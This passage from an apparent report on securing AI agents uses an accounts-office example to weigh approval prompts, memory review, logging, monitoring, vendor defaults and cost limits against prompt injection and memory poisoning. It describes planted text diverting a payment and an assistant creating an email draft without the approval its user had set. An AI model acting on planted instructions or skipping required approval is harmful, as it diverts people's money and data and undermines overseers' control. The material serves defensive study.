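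The software behind the last screen did better when it could block actions itself. With one agent, it reduced completed unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. The software needs complete records of what the agent's tools did and doesn't rely on the agent's own explanation, which an attacker might have influenced.

A useful approval prompt would show the clerk that the account number came from a document received in January, that the office has never paid this account, and that no other record confirms it. She could then phone the supplier to check the number. If the prompt showed only a request to pay Acme Ltd $4,000, she would have none of these details to check.

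Companies can also check the reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, and rotating people between tasks. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output. In the clerk's office, a colleague could review the new accounts, because the clerk wants to finish the payment run.

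### Reading and deleting memories

An assistant can also let the clerk read its notes and delete the wrong ones. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often people do this, or whether they recognise a poisoned note. Li, Dai and colleagues' memory scenarios tested whether people noticed an attack during a task, but not whether they inspected what the agent had stored.

The evidence on approvals gives little reason to expect that people will review long lists of notes carefully. Asking them to approve each note before the agent saves it would mean more prompts. OpenAI's guide recommends that companies isolate and review persistent memory, but doesn't explain how to review it.

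A short list would be easier to check, such as the account numbers saved from outside documents since the last payment run, with links to those documents. Making such a list requires records of where each note came from.

### What logs and monitoring reveal

Logs can help the office reconstruct what happened. OpenAI recommends recording who started a task, which agent carried it out, what the agent did and where, which approvals it had, and what changed as a result. The log should also include what the agent saved to memory and retrieved from it, so that the office can trace a delayed attack on memory.

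Monitoring may give an earlier warning. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal their early attempts. Software can also pause an agent when its behaviour departs from its usual pattern. In the accounts office, the software might flag a first payment to an account, or a session that opens records unrelated to its task.

But a new supplier's first payment is unusual even when it is genuine, and a payment to a poisoned account looks normal once the office has made several. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors add that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and their logs are often large and repetitive. They recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs and having a person review any request to delete logs.

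An alert limits the damage only if someone can still act on it. If the bank holds new payments for a day, an alert within an hour may save the money. An alert about stolen data comes too late to get the data back. The office also has to revoke the assistant's credentials, because stopping a task doesn't necessarily cancel the assistant's access.

### What vendors now choose by default

Anthropic has moved away from asking people to approve every action. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on these plans. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

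For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products in May and June, before these changes. Codex asked the user for permission by default, with automatic review off. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, but its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner conclude that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

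OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing requests from ChatGPT. It is meant to prevent data theft, but planted text can still make an answer wrong. Willison welcomes the setting because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but thinks its existence implies that ChatGPT's defaults don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security considers the loss of function worthwhile for people at high risk, but not for everyone.

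### Whether the limits cost too much

Strict limits can remove much of what people want from an agent. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day, which would be less convenient if it had to ask permission each time. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses don't fit the Rule of Two, such as background work when nobody is available to approve actions. OpenAI warns that too much friction can push people towards tools with fewer safeguards. Anthropic reports that engineers at the software company Gusto who were tired of permission prompts had begun to bypass the checks.

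Supporters of strict limits reply that some uses should accept this drawback or not go ahead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors prioritise containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes over efficiency. David C would decline uses that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation that it resists injection, and would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

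How much an office should give up depends on what it could lose. Suppose the assistant saves $400 worth of work a month. If p is the monthly chance of a successful attack and L is the resulting loss, the assistant is worth using only if

p × L < $400

For a diverted payment of $20,000, p must be below 2%, and for a leak that would cost $5 million, below 0.008%, or one in 12,500. An office can't easily show that p is that low, because it depends on what attackers try next. The office has more control over L, which it can reduce by limiting payments and restricting what the assistant can access. The office could let the assistant prepare payments only to accounts the clerk has already verified, and leave new suppliers to her. She would do a little more work each month, but the January document could no longer divert a payment by itself.
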